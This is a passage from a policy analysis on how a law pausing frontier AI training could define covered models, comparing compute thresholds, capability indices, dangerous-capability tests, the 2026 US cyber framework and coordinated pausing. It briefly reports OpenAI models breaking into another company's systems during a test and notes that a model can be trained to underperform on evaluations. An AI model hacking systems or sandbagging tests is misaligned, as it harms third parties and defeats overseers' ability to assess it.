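| Stage | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model reads 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 |
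| Reinforcement learning | The model writes 15 trillion tokens and trains on all of them | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Later fine-tuning | 1% of pre-training | 0.04 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | A model with a trillion active parameters writes 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 10.4 × 10^25 |

Heim and Koessler's rule would put this model at 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the original run, which gives 8.4 × 10^25. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also includes synthetic data generation, which brings the total to 10.4 × 10^25. If California counted synthetic data too, the same model would qualify as a frontier model there.

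Under a pause, a developer near the threshold would gain months of work by counting compute more narrowly. A pause law would therefore need to list the training stages that count and specify how to treat failed runs, which SB 53's wording leaves open.

Counting the compute used in every stage of training would still understate the effect of the later stages. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while using little compute. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to account for this.

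### The thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110 introduced a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into American law in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, finds no strong technical basis for the figure. California and New York nonetheless use it in their own laws. New York's RAISE Act originally also set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

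The newest entry is California's SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it combines the EU's lower compute threshold with a test of research spending.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of exceeding it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10^23 | One of two signs that a model is general-purpose | Non-binding guidance |
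| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk, which the developer can dispute | Enacted |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biology) | Developer must report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | A foundation model becomes a frontier model | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Enacted |
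| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | As in California | Draft in the US House |
| California SB 27 | 10^25, plus over $1 billion a year in research spending | Limits on research compute and internal use | Bill |

An early draft of a Chinese AI law also listed training compute among several criteria for "critical AI", according to Heim and Koessler.

SB 53 can apply before a model is fully trained. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold (as reproduced in California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A pause on training would need similar wording, because a law that counted only completed operations would not take effect until partway through the run.

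The same definition exempts small companies that modify large models. A start-up that uses 10^23 FLOP to tune a model already above the threshold is not a frontier developer, because its own compute is far below 10^26. But the wording, read literally, leaves a gap when two companies share the work. If one trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues with 4 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A pause could close the gap by covering anyone whose planned training would take a model's total training compute past the threshold.

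### Why lawmakers start with compute

Training compute is useful for a pause mainly because developers budget for it before a run starts. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's data or design. Testing a model's abilities, by contrast, requires access to the model, and a developer can train it to do worse on a particular test without making it much less capable.

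With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, which makes compute harder to manipulate. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers. At mid-2024 rental prices, which Heim and Koessler considered optimistic, the chips cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP. These figures exclude salaries and experiments.

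Training compute is an indirect measure of how dangerous a model could be. Research on scaling laws has found that models trained with more compute have a lower loss, which means they predict text better, and models with lower loss generally do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and people rely on them more. None of these relationships is exact. A small improvement in prediction sometimes comes with a large improvement on a particular task, and the danger also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is therefore "a very crude proxy for risk".

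They conclude that a training compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer attention, including tests and risk assessments, and the results would determine which safeguards the law required. Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the danger in detail only if it does.

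A pause on training does not fit this scheme well. Heim and Koessler would allow compute alone to trigger some precautions, provided that a developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. The EU's rule works this way, since a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. But a developer forbidden to start a training run would have no model to test. It could offer only predictions from smaller models, so in practice the compute threshold would determine whether the run could go ahead.

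### Hooker's critique and Anthropic's disclosure

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted. *Beyond Training* summarises her two main arguments. The first is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. The second is that thresholds do not account for abilities a model can gain after training from the way people use it.

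Heim and Koessler replied that thresholds are meant as a first filter, which Hooker had overlooked, and do not have to measure risk accurately if better tests follow. They agreed that the relationship could weaken as methods improved, but expected this to happen gradually. They also thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model match models trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

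It was hard to tell who was right because most large AI companies do not publish their training compute. That changed somewhat on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company used. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. The models below 10^26 FLOP included ones that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

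The count appears to include the later stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, though McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. A reply to the post points out that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. If they did, the threshold may still catch the models that matter most.

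The disclosure is nevertheless the best evidence so far that 10^26 is too high a threshold for a pause. A ban on training runs above it would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that were ahead of every rival when they were released. The effect on a law like SB 53 is smaller, because some of its duties apply to the company as a whole once it has a single model above the threshold.

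Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, and it cannot see its rivals' training data, so its belief that it uses less compute than they do is a guess. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, and he used it to support a rule that would burden Anthropic. Since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, which it expects to affect its own models more than most other developers'. The disclosure is too vague to tell how many Claude models that would cover, since "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean half of it, which is above 10^25, or a twentieth, which is below.

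McCandlish also argued that, because the law relied on the compute threshold, it did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The evidence for this claim is weaker. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but that could mean the harm was not serious enough to report, regardless of the models' compute.

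Events have mostly supported Hooker's first point. Developers with similar compute can evidently get quite different results, and the company that many regard as the leader has often stayed below the compute threshold that American states set for frontier models. Compute still matters a great deal, as McCandlish also stressed. A training run a thousandth of the size would not have produced these models in 2026, so a threshold can still rule out the vast majority of AI projects. But compute has become less reliable for ranking the few dozen models near the top, which a pause on frontier models requires.

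### How a fixed threshold drifts

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 after about 2.1 years. Executive Order 14110 was issued just over three years ago, in October 2023, and at that rate the compute needed would have fallen about thirtyfold since. An ability that would have needed 10^26 FLOP then would now need about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

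The threefold rate is an assumption, and the real rate is hard to establish. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pre-training loss going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time in both records.

Neither record shows how fast algorithms are improving, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute or finds better data. Loss is also an incomplete measure of a finished model's capability. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Efficiency gains in reinforcement learning would add to any in pre-training.

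Still, Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability may be a cautious assumption. If it fell fivefold a year, a 10^26 threshold would be ten times too high after about 17 months. If it fell tenfold, that would take a year. McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grew. If a legislature took two years to pass a pause, its threshold might already be out of date when enacted.

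Meanwhile, more models are exceeding the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The Center for Data Innovation reports that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so, and cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The think tank objects that a rule meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Falling prices add to the number: Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about tenfold over that period. An ability that cost $70 million in computing would then cost about $3.5 million, because it would take a tenth of the operations at half the price per operation.

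A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models while covering many that are well behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 3's capabilities by early 2030 with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below every frontier threshold in the table. By then, more than 200 other models would be above 10^26 FLOP, many of them well behind the leaders.

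Whether the law should cover all of those 200 models depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only frontier models, most of them should be excluded. If it is meant to cover models that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, including them might be right, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise the threshold as well as to lower it. It could be raised if research showed that models of a certain size are harmless, or if society became better at defending itself, for example by repairing software faster than attackers can exploit it. Someone has to weigh these changes as they happen, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers be able to change both the threshold and the metric it is based on.

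The projection also predates Anthropic's disclosure. If other companies have been improving their models without larger training runs, fewer models may cross 10^26 than Epoch AI expected. That would reduce over-coverage, but only because more capable models fell below the threshold.

### Ability that training compute misses

Distillation weakens training compute as a measure of a model's abilities because a student model learns from a teacher model's solutions. The teacher's developer may have used 10^26 FLOP to train it to solve a class of problems, while the student's own total can be a small fraction of that. The student can therefore have similar abilities to a model trained from scratch with far more compute. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a cheaper model from an existing one, including quantisation, which stores each parameter with less precision, and pruning,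 which removes parameters that contribute little.

A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but it would then cover thousands of small models that learned a little from a large one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate provision for distilled models, but amendments removed it. Distillation is a smaller problem for a pause than it may seem, because it spreads abilities that already exist and a student rarely goes far beyond its teacher. A pause on the strongest new models would also hold back the models that others could distil from them, though it would do little to stop the many companies that could distil models already on the market.

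Reuse of existing models causes a similar problem. A developer can start from a finished model, enlarge it or join it to parts of another, and train only what is new. The new training may use little compute even if the total, including the compute used to train the original parts, is large. A cumulative count handles this in principle, as long as the developer knows how much compute went into the parts. If the maker of a downloaded model never published that figure, a regulator would have to estimate it from the number of parameters and a guess at the number of training tokens.

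Extra computation when people use a model, often called inference compute, is the hardest case because it leaves the training total unchanged. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts. Repeated attempts help most when the user can recognise a correct answer. For example, an attacker trying to break into a computer system can tell whether an attempt worked.

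The extra computation is small compared with training. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it would use about 8 × 10^17 operations, or one part in 45 million of its pre-training compute. A single user can therefore pay for much more reasoning on a problem that matters to them. Agents add to this by letting a model use tools, keep notes and correct its own mistakes over many hours.

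*Beyond Training* illustrates the possible effect with an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. This hundredfold difference was not measured, and the real trade-off probably varies a lot between tasks. More attempts help little if the model has no chance of success, or if nobody can tell which attempt worked. But the paper finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the former American one accounts for inference.

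Legislators could add a limit on inference compute, but it would be hard to apply. Companies serve the same model to millions of people, and most of the computation goes to ordinary requests. Regulators would have to distinguish a person using a lot of compute on a dangerous problem from a company using the same amount for accounting. Nobody would measure the inference compute used by downloaded models. A developer can also choose how much inference to allow after the pause rules have already determined whether training could go ahead.

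Some rules avoid the problem by applying to companies or their research instead of single training runs. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet, and for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A company could come close to recursive self-improvement through a series of modest runs without any of them exceeding a high compute threshold.

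### Choosing a number for a pause

Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds because a mistake has worse consequences. A ban on training is about as strict as a requirement can be, so their argument would support a threshold above the 10^26 used in the reporting laws. But Anthropic's disclosure supports a lower threshold, since even 10^26 would have missed some of the most capable models of 2026.

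A threshold of 10^25 would be safer for a pause meant to stop the leaders, because it leaves a margin for efficient training and for improvements made after pre-training. But it would also stop developers well behind the frontier, including some only now reaching the scale of GPT-4. Fewer of these developers would be stopped if the rule also excluded smaller companies, as SB 27 does by requiring more than $1 billion in annual research spending. The combination would still miss a small company that built on somebody else's model, but such a company is more likely to spread existing abilities than to produce the next dangerous one.

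## Measuring capability directly

Lawmakers who distrust training compute as a proxy for capability can measure capability directly. They can rank a model's general ability against that of other models, or test for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. A model can count as frontier under one measure but not the other, so a pause law has to specify which one it uses.

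### Ranking models against the best

The Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month rule and the one-year rule of Brundage and colleagues compare a model with different predecessors. The Forum uses models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months, so models that companies keep to themselves are never part of the baseline. Brundage and colleagues use the state of the art. They also apply their rule to whole systems, so a developer might bring an older model back to the frontier by giving it better tools. The Forum says it made its definition broader than the state of the art to include more organisations in its work, which is a good reason for a membership rule but not for a pause.

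Both rules need a scale of general ability. A single benchmark no longer separates the leading models once they answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by using models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose models A and B took an easy mathematics test, and B and C took a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, so an analyst can compare A with C.

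A simple statistical model of this kind gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50% on it. The analyst fits C, D and a to all the known results at once.

The best score on this index rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, a model would need about 160 points in November 2026 to be within a year of the best model.

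The scores are too imprecise for a strict legal threshold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3, which is as wide as four months of progress. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older scores by a few points. If a statute set the threshold at 160, a recalculation could subject an unchanged model to the pause. A rule based on a one-year lag would be less sensitive to this, because the recalculation also moves the scores of the models used for comparison. Epoch AI's coverage of smaller models is also less complete, so a regulator would have to run many of the missing tests itself.

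A single score can also hide large differences between abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks with some independence), and older question-and-answer tests. In summer 2026 the best models were ahead of every human group on the scientific axis but had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist on the agentic one. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ in their ability to carry out a long cyberattack. However, the split index is less stable. Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, which moved some dates by months or years.

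### Testing for specific dangers

The most detailed thresholds for dangerous abilities are in AI companies' own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The thresholds for biology show how differently companies describe similar dangers:

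| Company and level | Who the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people with a science education | A new threat for experts, a known one for the others |
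| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause more harm, at a severe scale, than they could without generative AI |

These thresholds are all descriptions of capabilities rather than test scores, so somebody has to judge whether a model's test results meet them. Testers might ask the model questions written with biologists and compare its answers with those of experts, or run a trial to see whether novices do better with the model than without it. Only two of the companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

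The result also depends on the tools the model is compared with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps an attacker compared with the tools available in 2021. If it used the latest chatbots as the baseline instead, each new model might appear to add little, even as the total help available to an attacker kept growing. A pause law would need a fixed baseline for the same reason.

OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development. Those counts date from December 2025, and Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause two months later.

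Existing laws mostly leave the thresholds to the companies. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Neither provision requires a halt after a particular test result.

### One model under both measures

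OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, shows that the measures can give different results. It scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's index, well above any model that had been in wide use for a year, so it was a frontier model under the Forum's rule. A pause on releasing such models would have blocked its release. It would have lost that status by 17 December 2025 at the latest, when the stronger o1 had been available for twelve months.

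OpenAI also tested o1-mini for dangerous abilities, and according to METR, the model reached "medium" risk in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. That rating did not prevent its release under OpenAI's policy, and it would also fall short of the current "High" level, which concerns help for novices. A pause triggered at the "High" level would therefore not have applied to o1-mini.

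A capability threshold can also cover a model that a rule based on rank would not. In September 2026 OpenAI's Astra reached the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. In two years Astra will probably be far behind the frontier, so a rule based on rank would no longer cover it. It will still have the capabilities that put it over the threshold, although they may be less dangerous if defenders have fixed their software by then.

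### The US order of June 2026

In 2026 the US government chose a trigger based on dangerous ability, but for only one kind of danger. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop two things:

- a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model"
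- a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help to choose those partners

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The order sets no compute threshold and does not define generality. It also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The developer of a covered model can therefore decline the review, and the order does not impose a pause.

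Even a 30-day review is long compared with the time between frontier releases. R&D World (2026) cites a median gap of 49 days between a leading company's frontier releases in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. It also reports that the government had reduced the review period from 90 days.

The one real advantage of a classified test is that developers cannot train a model on the questions. But companies may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the threshold makes sense. *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that the order gives no criteria for selecting trusted partners.

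### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to more than ten companies the next day. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Its contents are known only from people who saw it or heard about the meetings.

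Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. To be covered, a model must be closed-source, have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a risk to national security. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part.

Unlike the order's definition, this one compares a model with other models, refers to national security risks in general, and excludes open models, which the order does not mention. A model apparently has to meet all the conditions, so the definition would not cover a dangerous model some way behind the leaders.

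Axios' sources said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A month later the definition was still unsettled. *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites a source who said the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. That may be enough for voluntary talks with a few companies, but a mandatory pause would need a definition that a developer could apply and a court could review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers worry the process will favour the large companies that helped shape it.

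The reviews would come too late to control training. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late submission makes the tests more realistic, but by then the developer has finished most of the training and may already be using the model internally.

The government has also restricted models outside the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, describes two cases from June. Anthropic took its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline in response to an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao that companies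 cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. Both cases were temporary limits on release, and neither relied on a published definition.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that it is based on independent audits and internal controls, and describes the overall approach as self-regulation.

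### What a cyber trigger misses

The order's cyber threshold could miss a general model that is dangerous in another field. For example, a hacking test would provide little information about the biosecurity concerns that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-Rosalind, and it would not directly measure whether a model can automate AI research. The framework's broader wording might cover both dangers, but people outside the process can't tell whether it does.

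A cyber test gives some indirect information about other fields, because a model that can plan and carry out a complex attack is probably good at programming and reasoning in general. But Mythos Preview's hacking ability increased far more than its weapons risk, and the reverse could be true of a later model. A pause that relied on tests would need at least one threshold for each major danger, and exceeding any of them should trigger the pause.

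### What excluding open models leaves out

In August, the advanced open models outside the framework included Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy argues that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with the US government. His argument is a good reason to expect little from including Chinese models, but it does not explain why American open models are also exempt.

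The exemption is easier to defend while open models are weaker. In June R&D World quoted Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, as saying that small models could not yet find security flaws independently. But some open models are large, and the AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption will become harder to justify as the gap narrows.

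Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model than for a closed one, since developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A pause with the same exemption for open models would also let their developers keep advancing while closed developers stopped. Within months, the most capable new models might be the hardest to control.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a system in which a dangerous test result at one company halts related work at all of them. In their terms, a model "fails" an evaluation when it shows the dangerous ability. The scheme has five steps:

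1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

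Developers would also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already in use. Alaga and Schuett want participants not to release frontier models openly, because nobody can restrict access to a model once it has been downloaded. The US framework takes the opposite approach to open models.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development after finding sufficiently dangerous ones. Experts would find it much harder to agree on what counts as "sufficiently dangerous". Alaga and Schuett set no threshold. They want it to be high because a pause is so disruptive, but a higher threshold is more likely to miss dangerous models, which they also want to avoid.

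Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, give a shared auditor the power to trigger a pause, or pause because the law requires it. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and might be politically achievable. However, companies that could lose billions of dollars might not trust a single auditor with that power.

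Antitrust law is an obstacle because competitors who jointly agree to stop making a product can look like a cartel. Some scholars and practitioners worry that a pausing contract would violate American and EU law. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust specialists, do not settle the question, but they suggest that each company could make a separate agreement with a third party, such as an auditor or the Frontier Model Forum. They also note that governments have granted exemptions in other industries. A legal duty to pause would be less of a problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with their rivals.

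Verification may be harder. In the voluntary version, nobody checks whether a company ran the tests properly or stopped work. Whistleblowers could help, and so could auditors with the right to read documents and interview staff. Under a contract, a company might pay the penalty and keep working. If companies used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

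The scheme also needs a definition of a "similar" model to identify which other companies' models to pause when one fails a test. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute, but don't specify how to measure similarity. Suppose one company's model fails a cyber test and a rival has used the same amount of compute to train a model for music. A rule based on compute alone would pause both. If similarity instead meant similar hacking ability, the auditor would have to test the rival's models before knowing which ones to pause.

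### When a low score is misleading

A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. Developers also have less reason to look for the best prompts and tools when a high score would stop their own work.

Even a careful test leaves considerable uncertainty. If a model fails 50 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. A regulator should therefore ask not only whether the model succeeded, but also how many attempts the testers made and how much time and computing each attempt had.

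Making tests harder also creates risks. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. In some evaluations, testers deliberately try to produce the behaviour they fear, which Alaga and Schuett compare to gain-of-function research, where scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

### Ceiling or floor

Kelly and colleagues at Google argue that most benchmarks show what a model can do at its best and hide how often it fails at simple things. Their *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four. Given several tries, the 18 models in the study could solve almost all of the questions, but they were often inconsistent when a question was repeated or slightly changed. The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra thinking time helped little.

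Reliability falls quickly when a model has to succeed every time. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each of four questions right, it will get at least one right 99.99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time. A pause policy needs to use whichever figure fits the danger it is meant to prevent.

For deliberate misuse, a model's best performance matters most, because an attacker can often try again and needs only one success. A model that fails at a child's puzzle might still find a serious flaw in a bank's software. A model's worst performance matters more when it acts alone over many steps. With a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps, it would complete them all without an error only 12% of the time, though it might notice and correct some mistakes.

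The safeguards' worst performance is crucial when a regulator decides whether to end a pause, because safeguards have to work every time. If a safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. So while the strongest dangerous ability that testers can draw out should trigger a pause, the safeguards' worst performance should help determine when it ends.

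### Tests that wear out and rankings that never do

Tests for dangerous abilities stop being useful when models reach the top score, because nobody can then tell how far past the threshold a model is. Published questions can also end up in training data. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept the rest private. A regulator could do the same while letting independent experts inspect the private questions, which would allow more scrutiny than a fully classified test.

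Ranking models avoids the problem of a maximum score, but some model always ranks first, so a pause based on rank would always cover someone, even if every model were harmless. The rule would also never provide a reason to end the pause, since the leader would still rank first after it was stopped. Brundage and colleagues point out that the number of covered systems would also depend on the pace of progress. Few systems would beat last year's best if progress slowed, and many would if it sped up, but the count would not measure how dangerous they are. A relative test can help a regulator decide whom to examine, but it should not trigger a halt by itself.

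### Compute first, tests second

One response to these problems is to use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and to start a pause only if a model above the threshold shows a dangerous ability in tests.

Suppose that developers plan 1,000 models in a year, of which ten would be dangerous. A compute threshold covers 50 of the 1,000, including nine of the dangerous ones. Tests identify 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-off:

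| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 9 | 41 | 0 |
| Tests only | 9 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Compute, then tests | About 8 | About 4 | 50 |

Using both rules stops far fewer harmless models and makes the testing manageable. But it misses one more dangerous model than either rule alone, because either stage can miss one. If better algorithms let half of the dangerous models stay below the compute threshold, the combined rule would stop only four or five dangerous models.

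The compute threshold can therefore be lower than it would be for an outright ban, since a harmless model above it would usually face only a test. This makes 10^25 FLOP easier to defend as a first filter than 10^26. Brundage and colleagues suggest that meeting any one of several thresholds could bring a system into scope, which would allow a separate threshold for dangerous narrow models that score poorly on general benchmarks. They also mention letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce the burden of covering too many systems.

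Even under the combined rule, a regulator cannot test a model before training starts. It could require tests at intervals during the run, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed, and stop the run if the partly trained model reached a threshold. It could also make each large run depend on tests of the developer's previous model. If that model had shown a dangerous ability, the developer could not begin a larger one until its safeguards were good enough. Otherwise, the developer could go ahead, but only with a limited increase in compute, because a safe result for one model is weaker evidence about the next when the two differ more.

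## How pause proposals draw the line

A proposal to halt development needs a rule that can be applied to plans, before there is a model to test. Some proposals limit the size of the training run, and others aim to limit a particular kind of system. They also differ in how they treat narrow AI and models already in use.

### Limits on the size of a training run

PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty, signed by every UN member state, that bans training general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" unless their safety is guaranteed. The 2023 open letter used the same phrase without a measure. PauseAI supplies one, and a model is covered if it meets any of these conditions:

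- it has more than 10^12 parameters
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP
- its capabilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's

PauseAI's proposed rule would apply to both training and release, and an international agency would check models for dangerous capabilities before release. PauseAI excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. However, it also wants the agency to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters, and it does not limit that requirement to general models.

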